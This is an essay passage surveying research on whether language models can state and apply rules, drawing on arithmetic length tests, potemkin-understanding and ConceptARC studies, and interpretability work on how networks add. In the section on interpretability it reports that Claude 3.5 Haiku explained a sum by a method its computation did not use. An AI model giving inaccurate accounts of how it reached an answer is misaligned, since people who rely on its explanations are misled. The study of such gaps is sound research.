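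A similar change, giving the model more room to reason, made a large difference to the questions about queues. Jiang and Zhai tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, on the same questions with different amounts of reasoning. For queues of up to 1,024 people, its accuracy on the first version rose from 77% without reasoning to 99.9% at the highest setting. At that setting, it also answered 99.4% of the reworded versions correctly. Most of its errors without reasoning therefore came from a limit that reasoning removes. In a separate test with 2,048 people, the model scored 94% on the first version at the highest setting but only 65% on the second. That test also presented the queues differently, so length alone may not explain the lower scores.

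The same remedy didn't work for some of the other failures. When Yan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to write a running total while it added in letters, its accuracy on the shortest sums fell from 55% to 29%. So the model's difficulty probably wasn't a lack of space for intermediate results, although the extra writing may have made the task harder.

If a model can add but sometimes slips, its errors should increase gradually as sums get longer, without a sudden rise just past the longest sum in the training data. Barman and colleagues trained Lucie-7B, an open model, on sums with numbers of up to 30 digits. It got 98.6% right within that range, 13.6% with 31 or 32 digits and 2.3% with 33 or 34. A constant rate of slips could not produce such a drop, so whatever the model had learned did not carry over to slightly longer numbers.

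But even a sudden drop in accuracy doesn't show which part of the task the model can't extend. Adding long numbers requires matching up the digits in each column as well as carrying correctly. The researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on numbers of up to 20 digits, and it got none of the sums with 21 to 24 digits right. They then trained it with an extra signal that marks each digit's position in its number but gives no help with carrying. With that signal, it got 73% right with 21 or 22 digits and 34% with 23 or 24, so lining up the columns was clearly a large part of the problem. But because the signal was present during training, it may have led the model to learn a better method rather than helped it apply a rule it already had. To show that the first model already had the rule, one would have to get correct answers from it without further training.

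Most of these figures describe small open models or models from 2024 and 2025. The most recent OpenAI model among them is GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may well succeed where GPT-4o or Qwen3-32B failed. The experiments also didn't let models use a calculator or run code. With either, a model could get the long sums right if it recognised that it had to add and copied both numbers correctly. Users often care most about that ability, but the tool would be doing the addition, so a correct total would be little evidence that the model could apply the rule to longer numbers itself.

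## Experiments that compare stating a rule with applying it

A teacher who doubts that a pupil understands "+2" can ask him to explain the order as well as carry it out. Suppose he says "keep adding two, however far you go" but writes 1000, 1004, 1008. If she had heard only his explanation, she would have thought he understood, whereas the numbers alone would have led her to think he took the order to mean something else. Together, his two answers suggest that he isn't using the rule he stated.

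If a pupil uses the same understanding to state a rule and to apply it, he should usually succeed at both, and a mistaken rule should produce matching mistakes. If he has memorized the words and writes the figures out of habit, there is no reason to expect the two to agree on a hard case. The comparison is especially useful for language models because their training text contains many definitions of common concepts. A model might reproduce a correct definition from memory, but it is much less likely to have seen a particular new example.

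### Why a short exam works for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why exams work. A haiku, as schools usually teach it, has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. An examiner can't test a student on every possible poem, but people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will say so when asked for a definition, and will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding people are likely to have.

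To make this precise, let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives 1 to each string it counts as correct and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is right. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people could have. A *keystone* is a smallest set S of strings for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \ \implies \ f = f^*$$

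A person who gets every string in the keystone right must have the right interpretation. But the guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h. If models' interpretations come from some other set, F_l, a model could agree with f\* on the whole keystone and differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the same name, and conclude that keystones are a valid test for models if F_l and F_h are the same. (Slightly less would do. Every interpretation a model could have needs to be one that a person could have, but not the other way round.)

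Kripke's sceptic allows any function as an interpretation, so for him no finite set of questions could be a keystone, a set that only someone who understands the rule would answer correctly. The argument about exams avoids this result by relying on the fact that people don't "quadd", or follow a rule that matches addition only for small numbers. We have long experience of how students go wrong and very little of how models do, so a model's exam result is weaker evidence of understanding than the same result from a student. This seems right, but it doesn't establish that models actually have strange misunderstandings.

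### Seven models and 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques such as the haiku, nine came from game theory, and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested how well each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly by asking it to classify examples, generate new ones that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

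The models failed 40% of the generating tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For classifying, the reported failure rate is 0.55, but the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing between yes and no would score 1. The models actually got about 27% of the classifications wrong. (In the conference version of the paper, Mancoridis and colleagues print 0.44 as the overall rate for classifying, but the seven models' rates average 0.55.)

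In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Given a poem to complete whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft" and, when asked, said the two words don't rhyme. The researchers think no human would give this combination of answers. However, in their formal argument, an interpretation is a set of verdicts, and GPT-4o's verdicts on the definition and the rhyme were both right. Its failure to produce a suitable word looks more like a slip in performance than a strange idea of what ABAB means.

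*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't use, so stating a definition correctly doesn't prove understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. When they required several correct classifications as well as the definition, the models' chances of getting all of ten further questions right improved only modestly. But that is a demanding standard, since someone who is right 95% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time.

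The post's author also regrets that no people took the test, and suspects that they would do better than the models. But the comparison uses error rates of 20% to 30% for the models, obtained by halving all the published figures, including those for generating and editing, which had not been doubled. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think no human who understood the concept would make. That claim is reasonable for the rhyme, but less so for some of the other tasks. One prompt in game theory asked for a table of payoffs with three rows, three columns and an exact number of outcomes in which no player could gain without another losing. A student who understood what such an outcome is might still need several attempts. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all their generating tasks in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of its generating tasks on psychological biases,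 but each of these results is based on at most eleven responses.

The classification task on biases asked models whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a given bias, such as "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people are more selfish than oneself. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of three psychologists. A model that disagreed with the psychologists may have understood the concept but misjudged the person who wrote the post. DeepSeek-R1 got about 41% of these questions wrong, but only 9% of the classifications in game theory, where the answers are less open to dispute.

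### Does a model accept its own examples?

A model that fails to use a concept correctly may have a mistaken but stable idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query to classify what it had written. A student who thinks haikus have 5-8-5 syllables would accept all the haikus she wrote, while a model with no stable idea would often reject its own examples. A model couldn't appear consistent by approving everything, because half of the items were meant to be non-examples.

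GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 2% or less. Yet DeepSeek-R1 had failed 39% of the generating tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. Self-contradiction this rare can hardly explain those failures, so either the model had stable misconceptions or something other than the concept made the tasks difficult. For instance, some prompts for literary examples also required a particular word and forbade pronouns.

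*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, gave ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, a wider set of tests covering 491 concepts. When the models had to produce a valid example and then judge it, they averaged 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, meaning they accepted about 94% of their own examples. They averaged only 0.60 when they had to produce a list of true examples. The concepts and prompts differ from those in the 2025 study, so the scores don't measure progress exactly, but recent models still sometimes reject their own examples.

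Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that the more consistent models were more likely to repeat errors that physicians had identified in models' medical answers. This correlation is based on only ten models, but it is not very surprising, since a model that applies the same mistaken standard when it writes an answer and when it checks it will be perfectly consistent.

### Grid puzzles that ask for the rule

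A model could have learned the definitions and examples of haikus and Nash equilibria from different texts. Puzzles with a new rule avoid this problem, because a model has to work out the rule before it can state or apply it. The best-known puzzles of this kind belong to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells beside their transformed versions. The solver has to infer the transformation and apply it to a new grid.

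*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used 480 simpler puzzles from the ConceptARC collection, each built around an idea such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". The models had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. The team then classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with all the examples, or inconsistent with them. On a sample that four team members classified independently, pairs agreed about 85% of the time.

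In one puzzle, each example shows several coloured shapes, and the transformation removes the highest and the lowest. A human participant wrote that one should "remove the top object and the bottom object only". Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same rule but referred to regions instead of objects. The models received the grids as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. Gemini 2.5 Pro used these numbers in its rule, which was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the colour's number, and remove the first two. This rule happens to fit every example, but it gave the wrong answer on the new grid. OpenAI's o3 proposed deleting all the smallest shapes, which doesn't fit the examples.

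The new grid showed that Gemini's rule was wrong, but in another puzzle the new grid did not show that Claude's was. The solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. In a hypothetical row with colours coded 3, 5, 8, each number occurs once and the second smallest, 5, is also in the middle. If the row were 8, 3, 5, the intended answer would be 3, but Claude's rule would still give 5. On the actual test row the two rules agreed, so Claude's answer was correct.

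The table shows how often models and people produced a correct grid, and what rules they stated when they did. The models received the grids as text, while people saw them as coloured images.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| o3 with Python | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
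| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Python | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Python | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 beats people by about four percentage points when we count all correct grids. When we count only correct grids with the intended rule, o3 scores 53% and people score between 54% and 68%. So people come out ahead, but we can't tell by how much, because for nearly a fifth of their correct grids the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. The 68% figure assumes that people had the intended rule in all of those cases.

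These figures also show that a single correct grid is weak evidence that o3 had the intended rule. When o3 worked without Python and stated the intended rule, its grid was right about 97% of the time. When it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples, its grid was still right about 61% of the time. A correct grid therefore raises the odds of the intended rule over such an unintended one by a factor of only about 1.6, while a wrong grid lowers them by a much larger factor.

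### An unintended rule is still a rule

Claude's rule about the second smallest number gives an answer for endlessly many rows that Claude has never seen, and it fits the examples just as well as "take the middle colour". Two or three examples can't exclude every rule but one. Beger and colleagues accept this and don't consider such rules incorrect, but they object that people wouldn't form them. An unintended rule may be evidence that a model grasped some rule, but it isn't evidence that the model grasped the one the puzzle's designer had in mind.

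The comparison with people is also not quite fair. People saw coloured squares, so they had no numbers to sort by. A person given rows of digits might well look for patterns in them, but nobody has yet tested this. However, not all of the models' unintended rules depended on the numbers. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. Covering part of a shape does make it look sparser, but the rule would wrongly pick a shape with a hole in it even if that shape lay on top.

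The rules were not very stable either. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the puzzles three times. The overall shares of intended and unintended rules hardly changed, but a model's rule for a given puzzle fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. A model that finds the intended rule in one run and an unintended one in the next may be consistently able to find rules that fit without consistently favoring the ones people would choose. The rule for a particular puzzle isn't stored in the weights, so the model has to find it again on each attempt.

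### What a higher score leaves open

The models in that study date from 2025, and the best models of 2026 score about 95% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original puzzles. Their rules therefore probably don't often give wrong answers on puzzles of that kind. But the score measures only whether the grids are correct. It doesn't show whether the models use the intended rules, or whether they could state those rules, recognise grids that break them, or apply them when the grids look different.

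Beger and colleagues ran a small test of the last point by replacing the ten numbers with symbols such as "!" and "?". GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The symbols carry the same information, so part of the model's success must have depended on the familiar numbers. It may have relied on numerical shortcuts, or it may read rows of digits more reliably than rows of punctuation marks. The newer models that score around 95% might lose much less, but that score doesn't show whether they would.

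*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) combined the grid puzzles with the method of the potemkin experiment. For each of 400 original ARC puzzles, a model had to use the rule in five ways. It had to write a Python program that carried out the transformation, say which of five pairs of grids obeyed the rule, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but these and two other models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

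Much of this fall could come from the added chances to fail. A solver with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. More interestingly, models often contradicted their own rule after writing a correct program for it. Such a program is better evidence of grasping the rule than a sentence in English, since the researchers ran it on hundreds of grids. But the models met each test in a fresh context and had to infer the rule again from the examples, so some of the contradictions may come from inferring different rules on different occasions rather than from failing to apply a rule already found. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were common to both. Asking for all five uses in one conversation, with the model's own program in view, would better separate these explanations.

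The researchers also wrote 50 new puzzles, on which the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least one colleague who hadn't written it could produce the correct grid, which shows that people can solve the puzzles but not how often they would pass all five tests.

### When saying and doing come apart

People often apply rules that they can't state. English speakers say "a lovely little old house" and would find "an old little lovely house" odd, but few could give the rule for ordering adjectives. Similarly, a model that solved many puzzles but stated no rule, or a garbled one, might still have one. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) contrasts a craftsman who can do her job but can't explain it with a language model that produces fluent explanations whether or not they match how it works. On this view, a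 good explanation from a model is poor evidence of skill. That seems too strong as a general claim, since in the ConceptARC study o3 produced the right grid far more often when it stated the intended rule than when it stated another.

The opposite case is a model that can state a rule but not carry it out. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when it tries to execute the steps. An ordinary program can run the same algorithm and get the right result. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) also attributes such failures to execution rather than a lack of access to the right principle, but concludes that models lack what principled reasoning requires. People who can explain long multiplication have a similar gap when they try to do it in their heads.

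*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives an example in which the obstacle is unrelated to the rule. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because the word, like the sums written in letters, reaches them as tokens. A similar obstacle may explain some of the literary failures in the potemkin experiment, since syllables and rhymes depend on sounds that the text doesn't directly represent. Someone who has learned French only from books may know what a rhyme is and still misjudge which French words rhyme.

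The ConceptARC puzzles provide a clearer case. When o3 received the grids as images, it got only 5.6% of the finished grids right, or 29.2% with Python. Yet it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles in the Python runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule for 23.5% and got 5.8% of the grids right. The models often misread the size of a grid or the position of a shape. Beger and colleagues reasonably conclude that accuracy underestimates what the models grasped. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite when a model states a rule correctly but fails to apply it. Which conclusion is right depends on why the model failed, and with the images there is independent evidence of an obstacle to applying the rule.

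A correctly stated rule may also have played no part in producing the answer. For example, models have described adding two numbers by a method that their internal computations did not follow. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched the rule stated with it, including when the grid was wrong. With text input, the grid matched the rule in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude. The models therefore did not usually state one rule and give an answer that broke it. But a grid can match several rules at once, just as 5 was both the middle number and the second smallest, so a match does not show that the model used the rule it stated.

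A wrong grid that matches an unintended rule is better evidence that the model used that rule. Few other procedures would produce the same mistake, such as removing a shape only because its colour has a low number. The models had to write the rule before the grid, so a more direct test would be to change the written rule, say from "remove the top object" to "remove the left-hand object", and then let the model continue. If the grid changed to match, the written rule would have influenced it. If the grid stayed the same, the model must have produced it in some other way.

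## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can test what a model's answer depended on by changing the rule it has written and seeing whether the answer changes too. They can do much the same with activations, by recording and overwriting them while the model is running. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, aims to find out how a network arrives at its outputs. Dr Decode relied on this kind of information when he ranked EQUATION, which computes falls from a formula, above LOOK-UP, which scored better.

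A language model passes a text through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring information to each token, and units called neurons transform it. After the last layer, the network gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities.

### Reading, removing and transplanting

The weakest method is to read information out of the activations. A researcher runs a model on many texts, records its activations, and trains a small separate program, a *probe*, to predict some fact about each text from the activations alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

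$$w \cdot x + b$$

where x is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that training fits to labelled examples. A positive total counts as a yes.

Much of the debate about probes concerns Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) reports that probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. This suggests that the model keeps track of the board. However, the activations might record only the moves, and a probe that had learned the rules of Othello during its own training could then work out the board. Even if the activations do contain information about the board, the model may not use it.

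Those first probes were small networks, which can do some computation of their own. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that linear probes later succeeded too, once researchers used them to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than what colour it was. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of activations, so it is less likely to be working out the board itself. But its success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

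Testing whether a model uses the information in its activations requires changing them. When researchers altered Othello-GPT's activations so that they represented a black disc as white, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was evidently using that information.

Another kind of intervention, *ablation*, removes a component by setting its activations to zero or to their average. If the model can then no longer add, the component was necessary in some way. But it may not perform the addition itself, just as a radio can't play without its fuse even though the fuse doesn't produce the music.

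Transplanting activations from one run to another gives more specific evidence. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) ran a model on "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activations with those it had produced on "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises, the component was carrying something specific to the calculation. Damaging the component might also make 158 less likely, but it would not tend to make 38 more likely.

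### A network that memorised first and added later

Researchers have explained a network's arithmetic most completely for modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small one-layer networks to add on a clock with 113 hours. They trained the network in their main experiment on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

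The model soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

By then the network was adding numbers as angles. It first turns each number a into the sine and cosine of an angle w·a, where w is a whole number of turns divided by 113. It then combines the values for a and b with an identity from school trigonometry:

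$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A similar identity gives the sine. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. For 55 + 71, the angles add up to 126 steps round the clock. A full turn is 113 steps, so the network gets 13 without subtracting 113.

This would hardly work with a single slow turn, because the cosine is almost flat near its peak. If the angle goes round once in 113 steps, 13 scores 1 and 14 scores 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation at five speeds at once, with the angle going round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times in 113 steps. If all five had equal weight, 13 would score 5 and 14 would score about −2.

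Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also found the sines and cosines in the weights. This comes closer than any other result to working out what a network computes from its structure alone, and so to meeting Wittgenstein's demand for a criterion apart from what the apparatus does.

They also tracked the two methods separately through training by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The network first memorised answers. The trigonometric method then formed gradually alongside the memorised answers, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. That accuracy jumped only in a third phase, as *weight decay*, which keeps weights small during training, removed the memorised answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023),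 the memorised answers had until then added noise that obscured the general method's output.

The network's score on its training sums was perfect both when it had only memorised them and when it could add, so testing it on those sums alone could not have shown when the change happened. New sums are a better test, but they are misleading in the middle phase, when the network fails most of them even though much of the mechanism for solving them is in place. The memorised answers mask the ability, as researchers could confirm by removing them.

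This network accepts only 113 numbers, so a researcher can check every possible sum, leaving no untested range where a rule like quus could differ from addition. Even a complete check wouldn't settle how the network adds, because a table of 12,769 answers would match it on every input. Such a table would be a tiny version of Block's conversation machine, and it would easily fit on a phone, so one can't object that it is too large to build. To distinguish the network from the table, a researcher has to examine how the network computes its answers.

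Other kinds of network learn the same trigonometric method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) develops a theory of how the method arises in a simple two-layer network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports both the method and the delayed jump in a network that produces its answers as images.

Carrying makes ordinary addition harder for small networks. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, analyzed a one-layer model and found that it processes the digits in parallel, using different methods for different positions. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) adds that this model failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry must pass through four digits. A tester who knows that the model processes digits in parallel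 has good reason to try such sums.

### How larger models add

Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models, including Llama 3 8B, that had learned arithmetic from general text. Their prompts used numbers up to 1,000. They identified a circuit for arithmetic by transplanting activations. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the model kept 96% of its performance. In the later layers, where the answer emerges, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

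Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others, for example, respond when a particular number is even. For 226 − 68, several neurons each slightly raise the score of 158, and together they make it the most probable token. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a set of rules of thumb that each cover some cases. They classified 91% of the important neurons into recognisable types.

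When researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts that type applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other prompts generally fell less. The model still answered most prompts correctly because other heuristics raised the probability of the right number.

This mechanism also developed differently from the one for modular addition. The developers of Pythia-6.9B published copies of the model from many stages of its training. In the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, heuristics already accounted for most of its correct answers, and the researchers found no earlier method that the heuristics had replaced.

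In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe three medium-sized models very differently. They argue that the activations for successive numbers lie along a helix, which the models manipulate to add, and they compare this process to a clock. One of the models, GPT-J, is also among the four that Nikankin and colleagues examined. The two descriptions may be closer than they sound, because a neuron that responds to even numbers can be described as either a rule of thumb or a wave that repeats every two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves but consider them only part of the mechanism.

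The interpretability company Goodfire found a more unified mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), one group of neurons in layer 18 adds numbers by their remainders. To add 6 and 8, these neurons separately compute the total's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. The same neurons work out which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

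When the researchers pushed the output of this module towards another number, the model named a different month. They had to use activations many times larger than those that occur naturally, so they describe their account as compelling but incomplete. If it is right, the model uses the same mechanism for sums, weekdays and months, which would be surprising if it had only learned tricks tied to particular numerals. Yet the same model got most sums of up to 20 digits wrong. A model can have a fairly general way of adding short numbers without being able to extend it reliably to long ones.

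Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to find the order in which information becomes readable. The form of the sum, such as whether both numbers are the same, was readable by about layer 14 of 32. Carries and totals followed at around layer 19, and the separate digits of the answer were clearest after layer 28. Yan takes this sequence as a sign that the model computes its answers instead of recalling them. The sequence suggests intermediate processing, but Yan read the activations without changing them. Carries and totals also became readable at about the same depth, so the probes don't show that the model used the carries to reach the total.

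### The sum that a model explained wrongly

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, on many tasks. The best-known example from the project is 36 + 59. Beckmann and Queloz describe several calculations that ran in parallel and together gave 95. One put the total at roughly 92, and another determined the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9.

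When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model gave the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This method is correct, but the network had not used it to get the answer. Many texts explain addition this way, and the model presumably learned to give the explanation separately from learning to add.

People do this too. Someone who simply remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 may describe a calculation she didn't do if asked how she got the answer. Even so, the example means that a correct description of a rule, given after a correct answer, is poor evidence that the rule produced the answer. Steps that a model writes before its answer are different because they become part of the text it uses to compute the rest, so they can influence the answer even if they don't describe everything that happens inside the model.

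### Mechanisms that continue a pattern

An *induction head* is a simple circuit that continues patterns. If "Michael" appears again in a text that earlier contained "Michael Jordan", the circuit makes "Jordan" more probable as the next token. Beckmann and Queloz explain that it needs two attention heads. The first marks "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, the second finds a token with that mark and copies it. The circuit works just as well for a random string of tokens that has never occurred before, so it doesn't rely on having memorized particular names.

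An induction head can continue 3, 7, 3, 7, 3 with 7, but it can't continue 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because there is no earlier 10 to copy. *Successor heads*, which Rhys Gould and colleagues described in 2024, raise the probability of the next item in a familiar order, such as Tuesday after Monday or 9 after 8. To apply "+2", a model would still need something that represents the size of the step, which it has to get from the prompt.

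Several groups have looked for where a model stores what it has just learned from a prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts with examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task. They averaged the activations of these heads over many prompts to produce a single list of numbers, the function vector. When they added this vector to the activations for a prompt without examples, the model often did the task anyway, even in the middle of ordinary prose.

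Roee Hendel and colleagues found something similar at about the same time and called it a task vector. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that inserting such a vector can partially recover the behaviour the examples would have produced. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extends the method to models that also accept images as input.

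A vector averaged over many prompts might represent something that isn't present when the model processes any single prompt. To avoid this problem, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) takes the vector from one prompt, inserts it into another whose examples give no useful information, and tests whether the correct answer then becomes the most probable.

A function vector seems a good candidate for the state of understanding a rule that a user has just supplied. It helps cause the model's answers, and it is separate from any particular answer, since the same vector works for words that weren't among the examples. However, it exists only in the activations for one text, so it can't be the lasting ability that a model has between conversations.

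It is also unclear how much of the rule the vector contains. A vector for opposites, for example, may only select an ability that the weights already contain. Todd and colleagues found that adding two vectors sometimes makes a model perform a new, combined task, so the vectors are probably more than arbitrary labels. A newly invented rule, such as "add 2, but add 4 after a number ending in 6", would be a harder test. Researchers could take a vector from a prompt that follows this rule and insert it into a prompt without any examples. If the model then wrote 14 after 12 and 20 after 16, the vector would seem to contain the exception as well as the general instruction. A vector that only selected "add 2" would lead to 18 after 16, and one that only selected "add 4" would lead to 16 after 12.

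### Grid puzzles seen from inside

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) examined both the answers and the activations of models that had to infer a new rule. Their ConceptARC-100 collection contains 1,600 grid puzzles built around the same 16 ideas as the earlier ConceptARC set. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. This is far more test grids than usual, so a lucky answer has less effect on the score.

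The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, and no other model solved all ten more often. Unsolvable puzzles can't explain most of the failures, because the models together solved all ten grids in 69% of the puzzles. The researchers tested only open models, so the strongest models of 2026 might do much better.

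The 23% is not the share of puzzles whose rule the model had found, because a solver that knows the rule but has a 10% chance of error on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time. If every grid had the same independent 63% chance of success, the model would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. Its successes are instead concentrated in certain puzzles, as one would expect if it finds a workable rule for some and not for others.

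Mondorf and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the third example, when a model has all the information it needs to infer the rule. They then tested whether puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recolouring or removing objects, have more similar activations than puzzles that call for different ones. By chance, this would be true in 50% of comparisons. In Qwen3.5-27B, it was true in 73% at layer 39, and in 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike.

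A rule also specifies which objects the operation applies to. "Recolour the objects inside the rectangle" and "recolour the objects above the line" share an operation but select different objects. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which objects the rule selects, the figure at the same layer was only 58%. A probe might still find that information, but the activations are not mainly organised around it.

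A much smaller network in the same study shows how little such clustering can prove. VARC, which the researchers trained from scratch on the puzzles' examples, learned a list of numbers to represent each puzzle. These lists clustered by operation even more strongly, at 86%, yet VARC solved all ten grids in only 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle instead of three, it solved all ten in 58%. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that models rely on the clusters. They suggest testing this by moving a puzzle's activations towards another cluster and checking whether the answer changes to match.

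### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models have some forms of understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding according to what a model connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers found a pattern of activation in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it to ten times its usual maximum, the model's replies identified it as the bridge. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects things into facts, which may be fixed, such as the bridge's location in San Francisco, or changing, such as the positions of the discs in Othello. *Principled understanding* connects many facts through one principle. The main example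 is the network that learned modular addition, which replaced thousands of separate answers with a compact method for computing them.

By this standard, the network gained principled understanding while its score on the training sums stayed at 100%. An induction head follows a general procedure, but it doesn't meet the standard because the procedure doesn't unify any facts.

A pocket calculator is a harder case because it too has a compact circuit that gives the right total for every sum it can display, yet few people would say it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its method, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. But suppose an engineer copied the trained network's weights into a new machine. The copy would work in the same way without having discovered anything. If it understands modular addition, discovery isn't necessary, and we need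 another reason to deny that the calculator understands addition. If it doesn't, understanding depends on a system's history as well as on what is inside it.

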